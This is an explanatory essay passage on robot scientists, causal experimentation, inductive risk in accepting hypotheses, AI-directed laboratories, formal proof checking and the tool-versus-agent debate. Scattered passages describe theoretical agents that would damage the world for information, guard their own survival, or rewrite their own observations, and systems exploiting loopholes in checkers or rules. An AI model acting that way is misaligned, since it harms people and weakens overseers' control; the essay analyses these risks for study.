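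Suppose four hypotheses are equally likely and the other tests cost £50 on average. A £10 test can confirm or rule out just one of the four. It identifies the correct hypothesis a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves three, which count as two more tests in the formula. Its expected total cost is therefore 10 + 50 × (¾ × 2) = £85. A £30 test that splits the four into two pairs always leaves one more test to do, for an expected total of 30 + 50 = £80, so the program picks the more expensive test. If the £30 test cost £40 instead, its expected total would be £90 and the program would pick the £10 test. A £1 test on which all four hypotheses agree would rule out none of them, leaving two more tests and an expected total of 1 + 50 × 2 = £101. A laboratory that always ran the cheapest test would start with that one.

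King's team compared the rule with choosing tests at random and with always taking the cheapest test. In simulations reported in *Combining inductive logic programming, active learning and robotics* (Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues, 2001), the rule reached 80% accuracy in 4 days, against 6 for random choice and 10 for cheapest-first, although cheapest-first cost less in total. With real yeast, the rule was also cheaper. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports that it cost a third as much as cheapest-first and a hundredth as much as random choice. The science news site Hayadan gives the accuracies as 79.5% for the rule, 73.9% for cheapest-first and 57.4% for random choice. Nine graduate computer scientists and biologists also tried the task, and the best of them did about as well as the robot.

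The system's lead over the cheapest-first strategy was modest, at under six points, and the team already knew the answers. The trial showed that the loop worked, but the team needed a bigger machine to find something new.

### What Adam found

Adam, which King's team presented in 2009, had a freezer, incubators and robot arms. It could start over a thousand experiments a day, with a technician to refill supplies and remove waste. Its model of yeast covered about 1,200 genes and 800 substances. The team used it to study orphan enzymes. Biologists believe these enzymes catalyse reactions in yeast, but do not know which genes encode them.

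The *Supporting Online Material* for the 2009 results describes how Adam formed and tested its hypotheses. Adam looked for orphan reactions whose loss should affect growth, found genes in other organisms that code for the same class of enzyme, and searched the yeast genome for similar genes. Each match became a hypothesis. To test one, Adam checked which substances within two reactions of the orphan enzyme it had in stock, and compared their effects on normal yeast and on a strain without the gene. This method of choosing experiments was simpler than the expected-cost rule. Adam also repeated the 2004 task and did slightly better than the original robot.

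Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes and took more than 6.6 million growth measurements. Twelve hypotheses were new and passed a statistical test at the 5% level. Another six already had good support in the literature, and Adam had treated those enzymes as orphans only because its database was incomplete. Of the remaining two, one was not statistically significant and the other was probably wrong.

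Adam's best result concerned an enzyme in the pathway that makes lysine. Biologists had studied the enzyme since the 1950s without settling which genes code for it. Adam proposed three genes. The team purified the proteins those genes encode and tested them directly, and the results matched Adam's proposal.

Adam concluded, probably wrongly, that the gene BCY1 codes for an enzyme called glutaminase. All 11 of the substances it tried affected growth as predicted, but there is good evidence that BCY1 helps to control other enzymes, which may be enough to explain the growth pattern. Adam's model contained no control mechanisms, so its hypotheses could not include that explanation. More careful experiments of the same kind would not have helped, because experiments can only distinguish between hypotheses that have already been proposed.

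People also made many of the choices. The University of Cambridge credits two of its researchers with designing the basic format of the experiments, including the media and growth conditions. The *Supporting Online Material* describes restricting the search to orphan enzymes as "simply a heuristic to focus Adam" on areas where discoveries seemed likely. Lenat's rules about extreme cases served the same purpose in AM.

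### Does Adam act?

By the definitions used here, Adam counts as an agent, though only inside its enclosure. It has a robot arm add lysine to a well because of what the lysine may do to the yeast and what the growth will then reveal. If lysine no longer affected growth, and the model reflected this, every hypothesis would predict the same result, and the expected-cost rule would lead the program to choose another test. Kenton and colleagues look for this kind of adaptation in an agent.

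If Adam changes its store by acting on the world, then selecting experiments for their effect on the store involves selecting effects on the world too. A defender of the resource claim could reply that the yeast is only a means. This does distinguish Adam from a brewer, since nothing in Adam ranks yeast that grows above yeast that does not. But acting on something as a means is still acting on it, just as someone who breaks a window only to see what is in the room has still broken the window.

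Adam is an agent in much the same restricted sense as a chess program. It chooses among combinations of strains and substances, and its model contains nothing about the technician or the world outside the laboratory.

### Why watching is sometimes not enough

Perhaps a system could learn the same things without acting, by reading enough data. For many causal questions, it could not. Suppose that X and Y can each be 0 or 1, that X is 1 half the time, and that Y equals X 80% of the time. The four combinations then have these probabilities:

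| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X = 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

This table would result if X caused Y, with a fair coin toss setting X and Y matching it 80% of the time. Exactly the same table would result if Y caused X, with the coin toss setting Y and X matching it 80% of the time. A system could therefore estimate the four numbers very precisely from a million records and be no closer to determining the direction of causation.

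An experimenter can find out whether X causes Y or Y causes X by setting X to 1, whatever it would otherwise have been. If X causes Y, then Y will be 1 with probability 0.8. If Y causes X, setting X does not affect Y, so Y will be 1 with probability 0.5. Deleting a gene from yeast is this kind of intervention.

Expected information gain measures how useful such an experiment is likely to be. It is the amount by which the experimenter can expect the result to reduce uncertainty about the hypotheses, measured in bits. If the two directions start out equally likely, the overall chance that Y will be 1 after the intervention is 0.65, which has an entropy of 0.934 bits. Some of that uncertainty would remain even if the experimenter knew the direction: 0.722 bits if X causes Y and 1 bit if Y causes X, or 0.861 on average. The difference is the gain:

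$$0.934 - 0.861 = 0.073 \text{ bits}$$

That is very little for one trial, but passive observation gains nothing, and the gains accumulate over repeated trials. If 16 of 20 trials gave Y = 1, the odds would be about 47 to 1 that X causes Y.

Setting X alone cannot distinguish "Y causes X" from a hidden third factor that drives both variables, because Y would stay at 0.5 in either case. To tell them apart, the experimenter also has to set Y and see whether X changes.

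### Causal knowledge from someone who does not experiment

A system that runs no experiments can still reach causal conclusions if it makes causal assumptions. The most natural assumption is that causes come before their effects. If the records show that X always happened before Y, then Y did not cause X. But X and Y may still have a common cause, as when a drop in air pressure makes a barometer fall before a storm. A system could also assume that people are usually right when they describe one thing as causing another, which would let it acquire much of human knowledge, along with human mistakes. The system cannot check any such assumption against the same data, and if the assumption is wrong, the error spreads through its stored knowledge.

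Alternatively, the system can read about experiments that other people have done. If a library holds the results of a trial in which someone set X to 1, the system can use them to settle the direction as well as the experimenter could. But it then depends on what people chose to test and how well they wrote it down. King and colleagues complained that databases often labelled the deletion of a gene "lethal" without recording what medium the yeast had been on, which makes the label hard to use. The knowledge also still originates in action, because someone had to do the experiments.

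A third possibility is for the system to rate experiments while people choose and run them. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) proposes something close to this. Scientists choose which experiments to pursue, and AI keeps reviewing the hypotheses and keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. The system gets new evidence, but only people intervene in the world, which makes the arrangement attractive for designs such as Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, a predictor meant to have no goals.

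Having people choose the experiments slows the work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*, automated laboratories run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens. People under pressure to keep up may start approving whatever the system ranks first, and the arrangement would then be hardly different from a robot scientist. King's first robot relied on a technician to move its plates, but the technician did not choose the experiments. The division of labour is useful only if people sometimes reject the experiments the system proposes.

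### Is rating an experiment already a decision?

A rating of 0.073 bits is a prediction of how much a test will reduce uncertainty, and it can be accurate or inaccurate. A system can rate every test this way without selecting any of them.

Still, a test's information gain can depend on a good deal of selection. Information gain is always about some set of hypotheses, and a test that is very informative about one gene may be uninformative about another. Bryant and colleagues' program rated only a sample of candidate tests, which it generated with code that the user supplied, so it could not choose a test outside the sample, however informative. AM's interest scores openly reflected Lenat's taste. Information gain has a firmer basis in probability theory, but somebody still has to decide what the information should be about.

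*Return on Experiment* suggests a further standard for experiments in self-driving laboratories: the information gained per unit of resource used, where resources can include time, reagents, money, environmental impact and computing. A laboratory can report a separate figure for each resource or weight them and combine them into one score. Whoever sets the weights decides in advance whether saving a day is worth another hundred pounds, a decision that separate figures leave to the scientist.

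A ranked list that determines which test comes next is a decision, even if a person starts the test, but the rating alone is not. The list need not be an action, though engineers could accidentally make it one by training the system on how often scientists took up its suggestions, since exaggerated ratings might then score better than accurate ones.

### Agents whose only goal is to learn

A system whose only goal is knowledge is not necessarily harmless. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) defines a theoretical agent of this kind, which needs no teacher or reward and aims to explore its world completely and optimally.

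Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give the definition. The agent starts with every computer program that might be generating its observations and gives each a prior weight. When an observation arrives, it discards the programs that predicted something else. If ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs that remain after a history h, the agent's utility is

$$u(h) = -\rho(h)$$

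so it does best when its experience has ruled out as much as possible. At each step it works out the expected utility at a fixed distance into the future and takes the action that makes this highest. No real computer could carry out the full calculation, so this is a theoretical limit and not a design.

Ring and Orseau imagine giving an agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its own observations. An agent that seeks reward would use the box to show itself the maximum reward. An agent that seeks to predict correctly would show itself observations that are easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it would learn nothing from reading what it had just written. Orseau said in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment." The argument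 is informal, but it shows that seeking accuracy and seeking knowledge are very different goals.

The 2011 agent was designed for worlds without randomness. In a random one, it might watch a detuned television forever, because it could never predict the next flicker. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter fixed this in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* with an agent that does not count noise as information. The idea is the same as in the calculation above. The toss of a coin known to be fair has one bit of entropy, but the result gives no evidence about which hypothesis is true, so the information gain is zero.

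These agents also bear on the designer objection. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of several theoretical agents, gives one reason for studying them, which is that knowledge is an objective quantity, apart from the choice of model class (the set of hypotheses that the agent considers) and prior (the probability it assigns to each at the start). That exception is large, because a designer still has to choose both.

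The agent may not be harmless, because its utility function doesn't include the damage an experiment does. If breaking a dam were the quickest way to rule out theories about dams, the agent would have a reason to break it. It also has a reason to protect itself. When Ring and Orseau let the environment alter the agent's code, they expected the threat of death to make it "somewhat more timorous".

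The first robot scientist used a similar standard, favouring tests that would eliminate the most hypotheses for the money. It was safe because all 360 tests it could choose from involved yeast. Anyone who relies on a system having knowledge as its only goal should therefore check which experiments it is permitted to run.

### A laboratory that a language model directs

Language models now choose the experiments in some laboratories. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of reactions, and robots mixed and incubated them and measured how brightly the product glowed. GPT-5 then analysed the data and designed the next batch. According to R&D World, the system ran 36,000 experiments in six months.

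*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the cost per gram of protein fell by 40% compared with the previous best, and the yield per litre rose by 27%. The new cost was $422 per gram for the fluorescent protein used as the benchmark.

The companies set the goal of making protein cheaply, rather than gaining knowledge as such. Adam's experiments, by contrast, succeeded if they separated hypotheses. The companies' system therefore selected recipes for an effect that its makers wanted in the world, which makes it less like a library than Adam was. It also left a record of 36,000 reactions, but that record may show that a recipe works without explaining why.

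King's line of work has continued at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, where researchers have added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, the robot that followed Adam (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*). The new system can identify questions about yeast for itself, recommend experiments and evaluate the results.

A Google project shows what people may still do in a laboratory like this. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) reports that the project's software keeps an up-to-date digital copy of the workbench, including the liquid in each well and the supply of pipette tips. It checks every instruction for collisions and empty pipettes before the robot carries it out. In one screen, the system classed a molecule as an improvement, but a control experiment showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. The system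 then revised its design rules, and the next round went better. Google describes the system as a research prototype, and its scientists still review the sequences, check the protocols and watch the robot. The system selects the molecules they see, and they can stop any of these before it is made.

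## The vaccine batch: whether accepting a claim is a decision

King's team counted Adam's new hypotheses about yeast as successes if they passed a statistical test at the 5% level. At that level, a gene with no relevant effect would pass about one time in twenty. Nothing about yeast requires the 5% level, and with a 1% level the same measurements might have yielded fewer discoveries.

A system accepts a claim when it records the claim in the store as established, rather than just as probable to some degree. Most people grant that somebody's values affect which questions a system studies. If values also affect which answers it accepts, the designer objection goes further, because every established claim in the store would then depend on a judgement about what matters.

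### Rudner's argument

The classic argument for this comes from Rudner's six-page paper *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner first dismisses some weaker arguments, such as that scientists have to choose their problems and that they have personal preferences. Defenders of value-free science could answer that choosing a problem comes before the research, and that a perfect scientist would keep those preferences out of it. Rudner was looking for a value judgement that even a perfect scientist could not avoid.

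His argument starts from the premise that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has judged the evidence to be strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, in the ordinary ethical sense of "bad". Scientists therefore make ethical judgements as part of doing science.

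For example, people would want very strong evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison, but would settle for less when checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner also wondered what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the first atomic bomb, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

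In statistics, the judgement takes the form of a significance level. Rudner quotes a textbook of the time that lists 5%, 1% and 0.3% as the usual levels and describes them as established without any rigid theoretical justification. A designer who copies the 5% level into a program adopts its tolerance for error without thinking about it. Rudner wanted scientists to make such judgements openly, because otherwise they would make them haphazardly.

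### Children and monkeys

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgements, but concluded that scientists should therefore not accept hypotheses at all.

His example is a batch of polio vaccine. Technicians test a sample and find no active virus, which gives some probability that the whole batch is clean. Whether that probability is high enough depends on what happens if the batch is contaminated. But the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" does not specify who will receive the vaccine. A physician might want it for children and a veterinarian for pet monkeys, and the same evidence could be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children.

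A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all must therefore fail one of them. Always using the strictest standard does not help, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake. The problem is worse for scientific laws, which people use for so many purposes that an error could not be equally serious in all of them. Jeffrey proposes that the scientist report the probability and let the physician and the veterinarian each decide what to do.

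Whoever decides whether to use the vaccine batch still has to make a definite choice. Jeffrey compares this to skating on a frozen lake. A person can be 80% confident that the ice will hold but cannot fall only part of the way in. Many actions don't come in degrees as belief does, so somebody has to decide how much confidence is enough to act. Jeffrey leaves that decision to the person who acts.

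This suits the resource claim, since a store that contains only probabilities does not seem to need a view on children or monkeys. Some current designs, including Scientist AI, aim for this. It helps that publishing a probability does not change what is in the vial, whereas a forecast that a bank will fail can help cause the failure.

### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose that wrongly releasing a contaminated batch costs *a*, and that wrongly withholding a clean one costs *r*. Correct choices cost nothing.

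| | Batch is clean | Batch is contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | *a* |
| Withhold | *r* | 0 |

If *p* is the probability that the batch is clean, releasing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a* and withholding it has an expected cost of *pr*. Releasing is better when

$$(1-p)\,a < p\,r, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{a}{a+r}$$

Let *r* be 1 for both users. Suppose giving contaminated vaccine to children is 999 times as bad as wasting a clean batch, and giving it to monkeys is 9 times as bad. If the test gives a 0.95 probability that the batch is clean, the results are as follows.

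| User | *a* | Threshold | Expected cost of releasing | Expected cost of withholding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 999 | 0.999 | 49.95 | 0.95 | Withhold |
| Veterinarian | 9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.95 | Release |

The physician and the veterinarian agree about the evidence and still choose differently.

In real cases, correct choices can also have different values. In *Turns in the Evolution of the Problem of Induction*, Hempel (1981) gives the example of a company that has made a batch of tablets that are safe and effective with probability 0.75. Accepting the batch is worth 200 if the tablets are good and −1,000 if they are not. Rejecting it is worth −60 if they are good and 300 if they are not. The expected value of accepting is 150 − 250 = −100, and that of rejecting is −45 + 75 = 30, so the company should reject the batch.

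The threshold formula gives the same answer if *a* and *r* are the differences between the right and wrong choices. In this case *a* is 300 − (−1,000) = 1,300 and *r* is 200 − (−60) = 260, so the threshold is about 0.83. In *Evidence and Value Freedom*, Sober writes the same rule in terms of odds, which is often easier to use. The odds that the tablets are good are 3 to 1, which is too low because the ratio of *a* to *r* is 5 to 1.

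Sober also points out that the dependence runs in only one direction. A physician needs to know the probability that a drug is safe in order to decide whether to give it, but can estimate that probability without any view on whether doctors should withhold unsafe drugs. He writes, "Moral ignoramuses can assess the weight of evidence." If so, the seriousness of a mistake should affect the threshold but gives no new information about *p*.

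### What a store loses by recording "accepted"

Suppose the vaccine laboratory's database allows only one label per batch and uses the veterinarian's threshold of 0.9. It lists the batch as "accepted". A physician who takes this to mean that the batch is safe to use faces an expected loss of 49.95 instead of 0.95. With the physician's threshold, the database would list the batch as "not accepted", and a veterinarian relying on that label would discard it, at an expected loss of 0.95 instead of 0.45. Over a thousand such batches, the veterinarian's extra loss would be equivalent to 500 clean batches.

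Recording the threshold as well would help, but not enough, because "accepted at 0.9" could mean 0.91 or 0.9999, and the physician needs to know which.

The missing number matters even more when new evidence arrives. Suppose a second, independent test always passes a clean batch but passes only one contaminated batch in a hundred. A pass multiplies the odds that the batch is clean by 100. A probability of 0.95 is odds of 19 to 1, so the new odds are 1,900 to 1, or a probability of about 0.9995, and the physician can now use the batch. Someone who knows only that the probability was above 0.9 can conclude only that the odds are now above 900 to 1. This guarantees a probability of about 0.9989, just short of what the physician needs. The laboratory has done enough testing to clear the batch for children, but its record doesn't show this.

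Accepted claims are also risky to combine. If twenty independent claims each have a probability of 0.95, the chance that all of them are true is only about 36%. In the lottery paradox, which Hempel discusses, a fixed threshold for acceptance leads to contradictions. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing. A store that accepts every claim with a probability above 0.99 will accept that each ticket will lose and also that one will win.

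Keeping probabilities avoids the contradiction but takes more work. To combine claims correctly, a system needs information about how they depend on one another, and twenty yes-or-no claims can be true or false in more than a million combinations. A probability also depends on the evidence used to calculate it, so the entry for the vaccine should list the tests behind the 0.95. Otherwise someone might count the same test twice.

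Jeffrey admitted that his view would be hard to put into practice. He noted, for instance, that electrodynamics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws, without a degree of confirmation. This is less of a problem for a database, which can store that degree and still display the equations without it.

A laboratory can also turn the probability into advice that is easier to use. If the batch has a 0.95 probability of being clean, the laboratory can tell users to release it only if using a contaminated batch would be less than 19 times as bad as wasting a clean one. The veterinarian's ratio is 9 and the physician's is 999, so the veterinarian would release the batch and the physician would not, and the laboratory doesn't need to know who they are.

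### Is recording 0.95 also an acceptance?

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who says the probability is 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.95. If accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, so does stating a probability.

Jeffrey answered that accepting hypotheses about probabilities is no more a scientist's job than accepting any other kind. He still considered Rudner's point one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. He thought such difficulties might be fatal to it, but that even then they would not show that scientists do accept hypotheses.

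The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that Jeffrey's answer leads to an endless regress. If the scientist does not accept that the probability is 0.95, that claim needs a probability of its own, and so does the claim about that probability. In practice, the regress can stop quickly. The laboratory can estimate how likely it is that its model of contamination is correct, or that a technician misread a vial, and revise the batch's figure accordingly. It can print the final figure without first establishing anything about it, just as a kitchen scale can display a weight without containing a claim about its own accuracy.

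But Rudner's point does apply to how the laboratory produces the figure. Suppose the database rounds probabilities to two decimal places. A batch at 0.996 then appears as 1.00, and a physician with a threshold of 0.999 will use it when they should not. Whoever chose two decimal places made a decision that is dangerous when the vaccine is given to children, even though it is harmless when the vaccine is given to monkeys. The same is true of deciding when to stop testing and how complex a model to use.

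Someone also has to choose the rule that turns evidence into probabilities. Jeffrey acknowledges this in a footnote about the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had hoped to make the degree of confirmation a matter of logic but described the choice among possible measures as a practical decision.

Hempel adds that even a scientist who only calculates probabilities has to accept the evidence. The 0.95 depends on an entry such as "all forty vials tested negative", which the calculation treats as certain. Jeffrey later proposed a rule that averages over the possibilities when the evidence is itself uncertain. If there is a 98% chance that all the vials were really negative, and the batch is certainly contaminated if they were not, then the probability that it is clean falls to 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931, which is still high enough to give the batch to the monkeys. The rule can handle a doubtful reading,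 but someone still has to supply the 98%.

Rudner's reply therefore shows that a store of probabilities still depends on decisions, but these lose less information than a verdict of "accepted" does. A user can correct for a known rounding rule or ask for another digit, but can't recover a probability of 0.95 from the word "accepted".

### Deciding what to believe and how to act

Isaac Levi, another philosopher, replied to Rudner in 1960 but still held that scientists accept hypotheses. In his view, deciding what to believe is different from deciding how to act, and only the latter requires ethical values. Scientists who want the truth can accept a hypothesis when the evidence is good enough for that purpose. They should not prefer any of the competing hypotheses to be true, or treat one false belief as worse than another. They still need to choose how cautious to be, and they can suspend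 judgement when the evidence is weak.

Physicists showed such caution before announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. They required a signal so strong that background processes alone would produce one at least as strong only about once in 3.5 million trials. They were this strict partly because they looked for the particle in many places, which gave chance more opportunities to produce a false signal, and partly because their models could be slightly wrong. A false discovery would also have misdirected later research. None of these reasons concerns public health or anyone's income, although the physicists may also have wanted to avoid embarrassment.

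Hempel turned a similar idea into a formula. He treats acceptance as the act of adding a hypothesis to the body of scientific knowledge, and gives it an "epistemic utility", meaning its value for pure research. In his simplest version, adding a true hypothesis gains an amount *c* that depends on how much new information it contains, and adding a false one loses the same amount. The expected gain is

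$$p\,c - (1-p)\,c = (2p-1)\,c$$

which is positive whenever *p* is above one half. This threshold brings back the lottery paradox, as Hempel himself pointed out. He thought a better measure would also have to count simplicity and explanatory power, but doubted that anyone could define these precisely, and scientists do not agree on how to weigh them.

In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, Norton argues that Rudner uses "scientist" in two senses. In the narrow sense, scientists only investigate nature and report what the evidence supports. In the broad sense, they also advise governments and write manuals for making drugs, and in those roles they need to consider the consequences of mistakes. Norton adds that most hypotheses have no foreseeable human consequences. When Niels Bohr accepted his model of the atom in 1913, he could not have adjusted his standards to allow for nuclear weapons.

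If Levi is right, a knowledge-generating system could accept claims without judging the consequences or considering anything else outside its store. It would decide by a standard somebody gave it, as AM did when it ranked its concepts, but it would not be acting. Readers could still misunderstand its entries. A physician who finds "accepted" next to a vaccine batch is likely to take it as permission to use the batch, even if the entry means only that the claim met the system's standard for research.

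### Values inside the research

Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000 and applied it to an earlier stage of research. She discusses experiments on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause liver cancer in rats. Researchers have to choose a significance level, but pathologists first have to decide which tissue samples are cancerous, and some are borderline. Calling all the borderline samples malignant makes dioxins look more dangerous and may lead to stricter rules for industry than necessary, while calling them all benign may leave the public with too little protection.

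Suppose 100 rats receive dioxin and 25 develop tumours, while another 100 receive none and 15 develop tumours. If dioxin had no effect, chance would produce an excess at least this large just under 4% of the time, according to a standard one-sided test. The result passes at the 5% level but not at 1%. If the pathologist reclassifies one borderline sample in the dioxin group as benign, the figure rises to about 5.4% and the result no longer passes at 5%, so a judgement about one slide determines whether the experiment "found" that dioxin causes cancer.

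This problem is serious for a store of accepted claims but less so for a store of probabilities, which could record the doubtful slide as doubtful and give a range for the result. The change in the evidence from just under 4% to 5.4% is small, and it looks large only because it crosses a threshold.

Still, a store of probabilities would inherit any bias in how people classified the rest of the slides. A program that learned to read slides from cautious pathologists would copy their caution, and its designers might never find out. Douglas's example fits the designer objection well because the values enter through the data, before the system calculates anything.

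Douglas also raises the question of whether dioxins are harmless below some dose. The experiments may not settle this, so researchers have to rely on assumptions about how poisons work. A system could give each assumption a probability instead of choosing one, but somebody has to choose the starting probabilities, and with so little data they will largely determine the answer.

### Breaking ties

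Dressel argues in *Inductive risk* (2022) that even a perfect scientist should sometimes consider ethical consequences. He imagines an ideal researcher deciding whether to use a model. The researcher gives weight *T* to the benefits for science and 1 − *T* to all other consequences, then works out a threshold in the same way as for the vaccine. Since *T* can be 1, a value-free choice is possible, and Dressel concludes that Rudner was wrong to think scientists cannot avoid ethical judgements.

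But he thinks they should make one when the options are equally good for science. If one option would also do more good in the world, choosing at random would waste that benefit. Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties are common, especially in young fields where researchers can say only that a probability is between 0.3 and 0.4. When one option is clearly better for science, Dressel's ideal researcher chooses it.

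Dressel also considers the danger that scientists will impose their values on everyone who relies on their results. He suggests that scientists use values nobody disputes, consult the people affected, or at least state which values they used. For work that directly informs policy, he favours consultation, because readers usually can't tell what a study would have found with a different model.

This is reasonable advice for a human scientist, but following it would turn a knowledge-generating system into an agent. If a system chose between two equally good climate models based on which would lead to better policy, it would be selecting an output for its effect on the world. It would also choose differently if governments began to respond differently. It would still be acting even if the effect were good and it did this only to break ties. Designers who want to avoid this can have the system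 report the results of both models. If there is room for only one, they can have it choose at random and accept the loss that Dressel describes.

A designer who sets the vaccine threshold at 0.999 to protect children has considered effects on the world, but the program can apply that threshold without considering them. If the program adjusted the threshold itself to reduce the number of sick children, it would be an agent in a small way, even though its only output was the word "accepted".

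### When a checker accepts a proof

Rudner's argument depends on the premise that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. In mathematics, however, a proof can establish a theorem conclusively, at least given the axioms. With a proof assistant such as Lean, people or AI systems write the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language, and a small program called a kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. If every step does, the kernel admits the theorem without comparing a *p* with a threshold or using *a* or *r*.

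On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about how many operations it takes to multiply two square matrices (grids of numbers). The usual method takes about *n*³ operations for two *n* by *n* matrices. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that Strassen's 1969 method reduced the exponent to about 2.81, and that other researchers had brought it down to about 2.371 by 2024. Many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. OpenAI's model proved that it is exactly 9/4.

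The exponent theorem has a formal proof in Lean that is almost 258,000 lines long. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes rebuilding the proof and checking it with two different kernels, both of which accepted it. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and contained no "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing step.

The kernels would have returned the same result however serious the consequences of a mistake. If admitting a theorem counts as a decision, it does not depend on those consequences. They can still affect how much checking people do, since a kernel might have a bug, and someone with a lot to lose has more reason to run a second kernel. The risk of a bug matters more when an AI system is searching for proofs, because a powerful search for anything the kernel will admit could find a loophole in it, as Eurisko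 did in the rules of a war game.

People also have to decide how to state the theorem. According to Maier, the Lean version defines a method as a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, each costing one unit, and defines the exponent as the limit on how slowly the total cost can grow. The paper's main theorem also allows division. The difference is small, because Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division does not change the exponent over infinite fields (number systems such as the real numbers). The formal proof does not cover the paper's minimum number of multiplications or divisions for each size of matrix. A kernel can confirm that a proof matches its formal statement, but someone who understands the subject has to judge whether the statement matches what mathematicians mean.

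Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems divides the work along these lines. Software automatically verifies submitted solutions, but new problems must go through review before they join the benchmark.

The choice of axioms matters too. One step in OpenAI's proof concerns checking whether all the items in a list are different. It shows that the computation required must grow faster than the length of the list, by a factor that depends on some positive number, without determining that number. Lean's standard axioms allow such proofs, which establish that something exists without finding it. A mathematician who accepted only constructive proofs would reject this one as it stands.

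Whoever runs a store also has to decide what to do with proofs that nobody has formalized. OpenAI published its results in a public repository that, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, includes procedures for revising and citing the papers. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the repository, puts a "Lean" badge on results with a formal proof and quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues". Maier reports that OpenAI withdrew three unformalized papers in October after someone found a sign error. For a result without a badge, readers still have to decide, as Rudner described, how sure they need to be before they build on it.

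A kernel also cannot identify which theorems are important. The step about lists implied the first result of its kind for ordinary circuits, on a problem open since the 1970s. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, nobody at OpenAI noticed this implication until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. Go Check Yourself then wrote a formal proof of the link to circuits, which OpenAI had left in ordinary prose.

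AM could rate how interesting conjectures were but could not prove them. A Lean kernel can check a proof, but it gives a major theorem and a trivial one the same status.

Formal proof also does not help much with the vaccine. Lean could confirm that a probability of 0.95 follows from a certain model and forty negative tests, but not that the technician tested the right vials.

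## Google Maps: systems that report plans but do not carry them out

A physician who learns that a vaccine batch has a 0.95 probability of being clean still has to decide what to do with the batch. Google Maps also recommends an action. It compares routes to a destination and suggests one, and the driver decides whether to take it.

The example became well known through a dispute about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a research group, now called MIRI, that wanted to give powerful AI safe goals. He thought the group had overlooked a simpler possibility, that an AGI might work like Google Maps and have no goals at all.

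### Two programs with the same first step

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a reader's repost of the relevant part of the essay, describes Google Maps as scoring each possible route on things like distance and likely traffic, then displaying the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick anyone, because it does not use the driver's actions to maximise anything.

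His general definition compares two programs. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they already have. A "tool" then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action, its likely intermediate effects and other actions that score well. An "agent" carries the action out. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the step that follows can therefore build either one. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its top candidates with their scores instead.

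Karnofsky contrasted a tool with an "oracle", an AI that has goals of its own and that people confine so that it can only answer questions. A tool would have no goals to confine. He also considered the worry that a program might have to act, by collecting data, to score plans well. He answered that a tool takes its data as fixed and, if more would help, prints a suggestion to collect it. He expected people to stop reviewing some of these suggestions once experience had shown that the steps worked as intended. The system then carries out those steps by itself instead of only suggesting them.

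### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied the same year. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a 2023 retrospective on the dispute, summarizes his reply in two main points: tool AI is hard to build, and it is not obvious that AGI should or will be developed that way.

One difficulty is that there are too many possible plans for any program to score them all. A trip with 20 junctions and three ways out of each has about 3.5 billion possible routes, and a plan for curing a disease could take far more forms. The program therefore needs shortcuts for choosing which plans to score, and the user never sees the rest.

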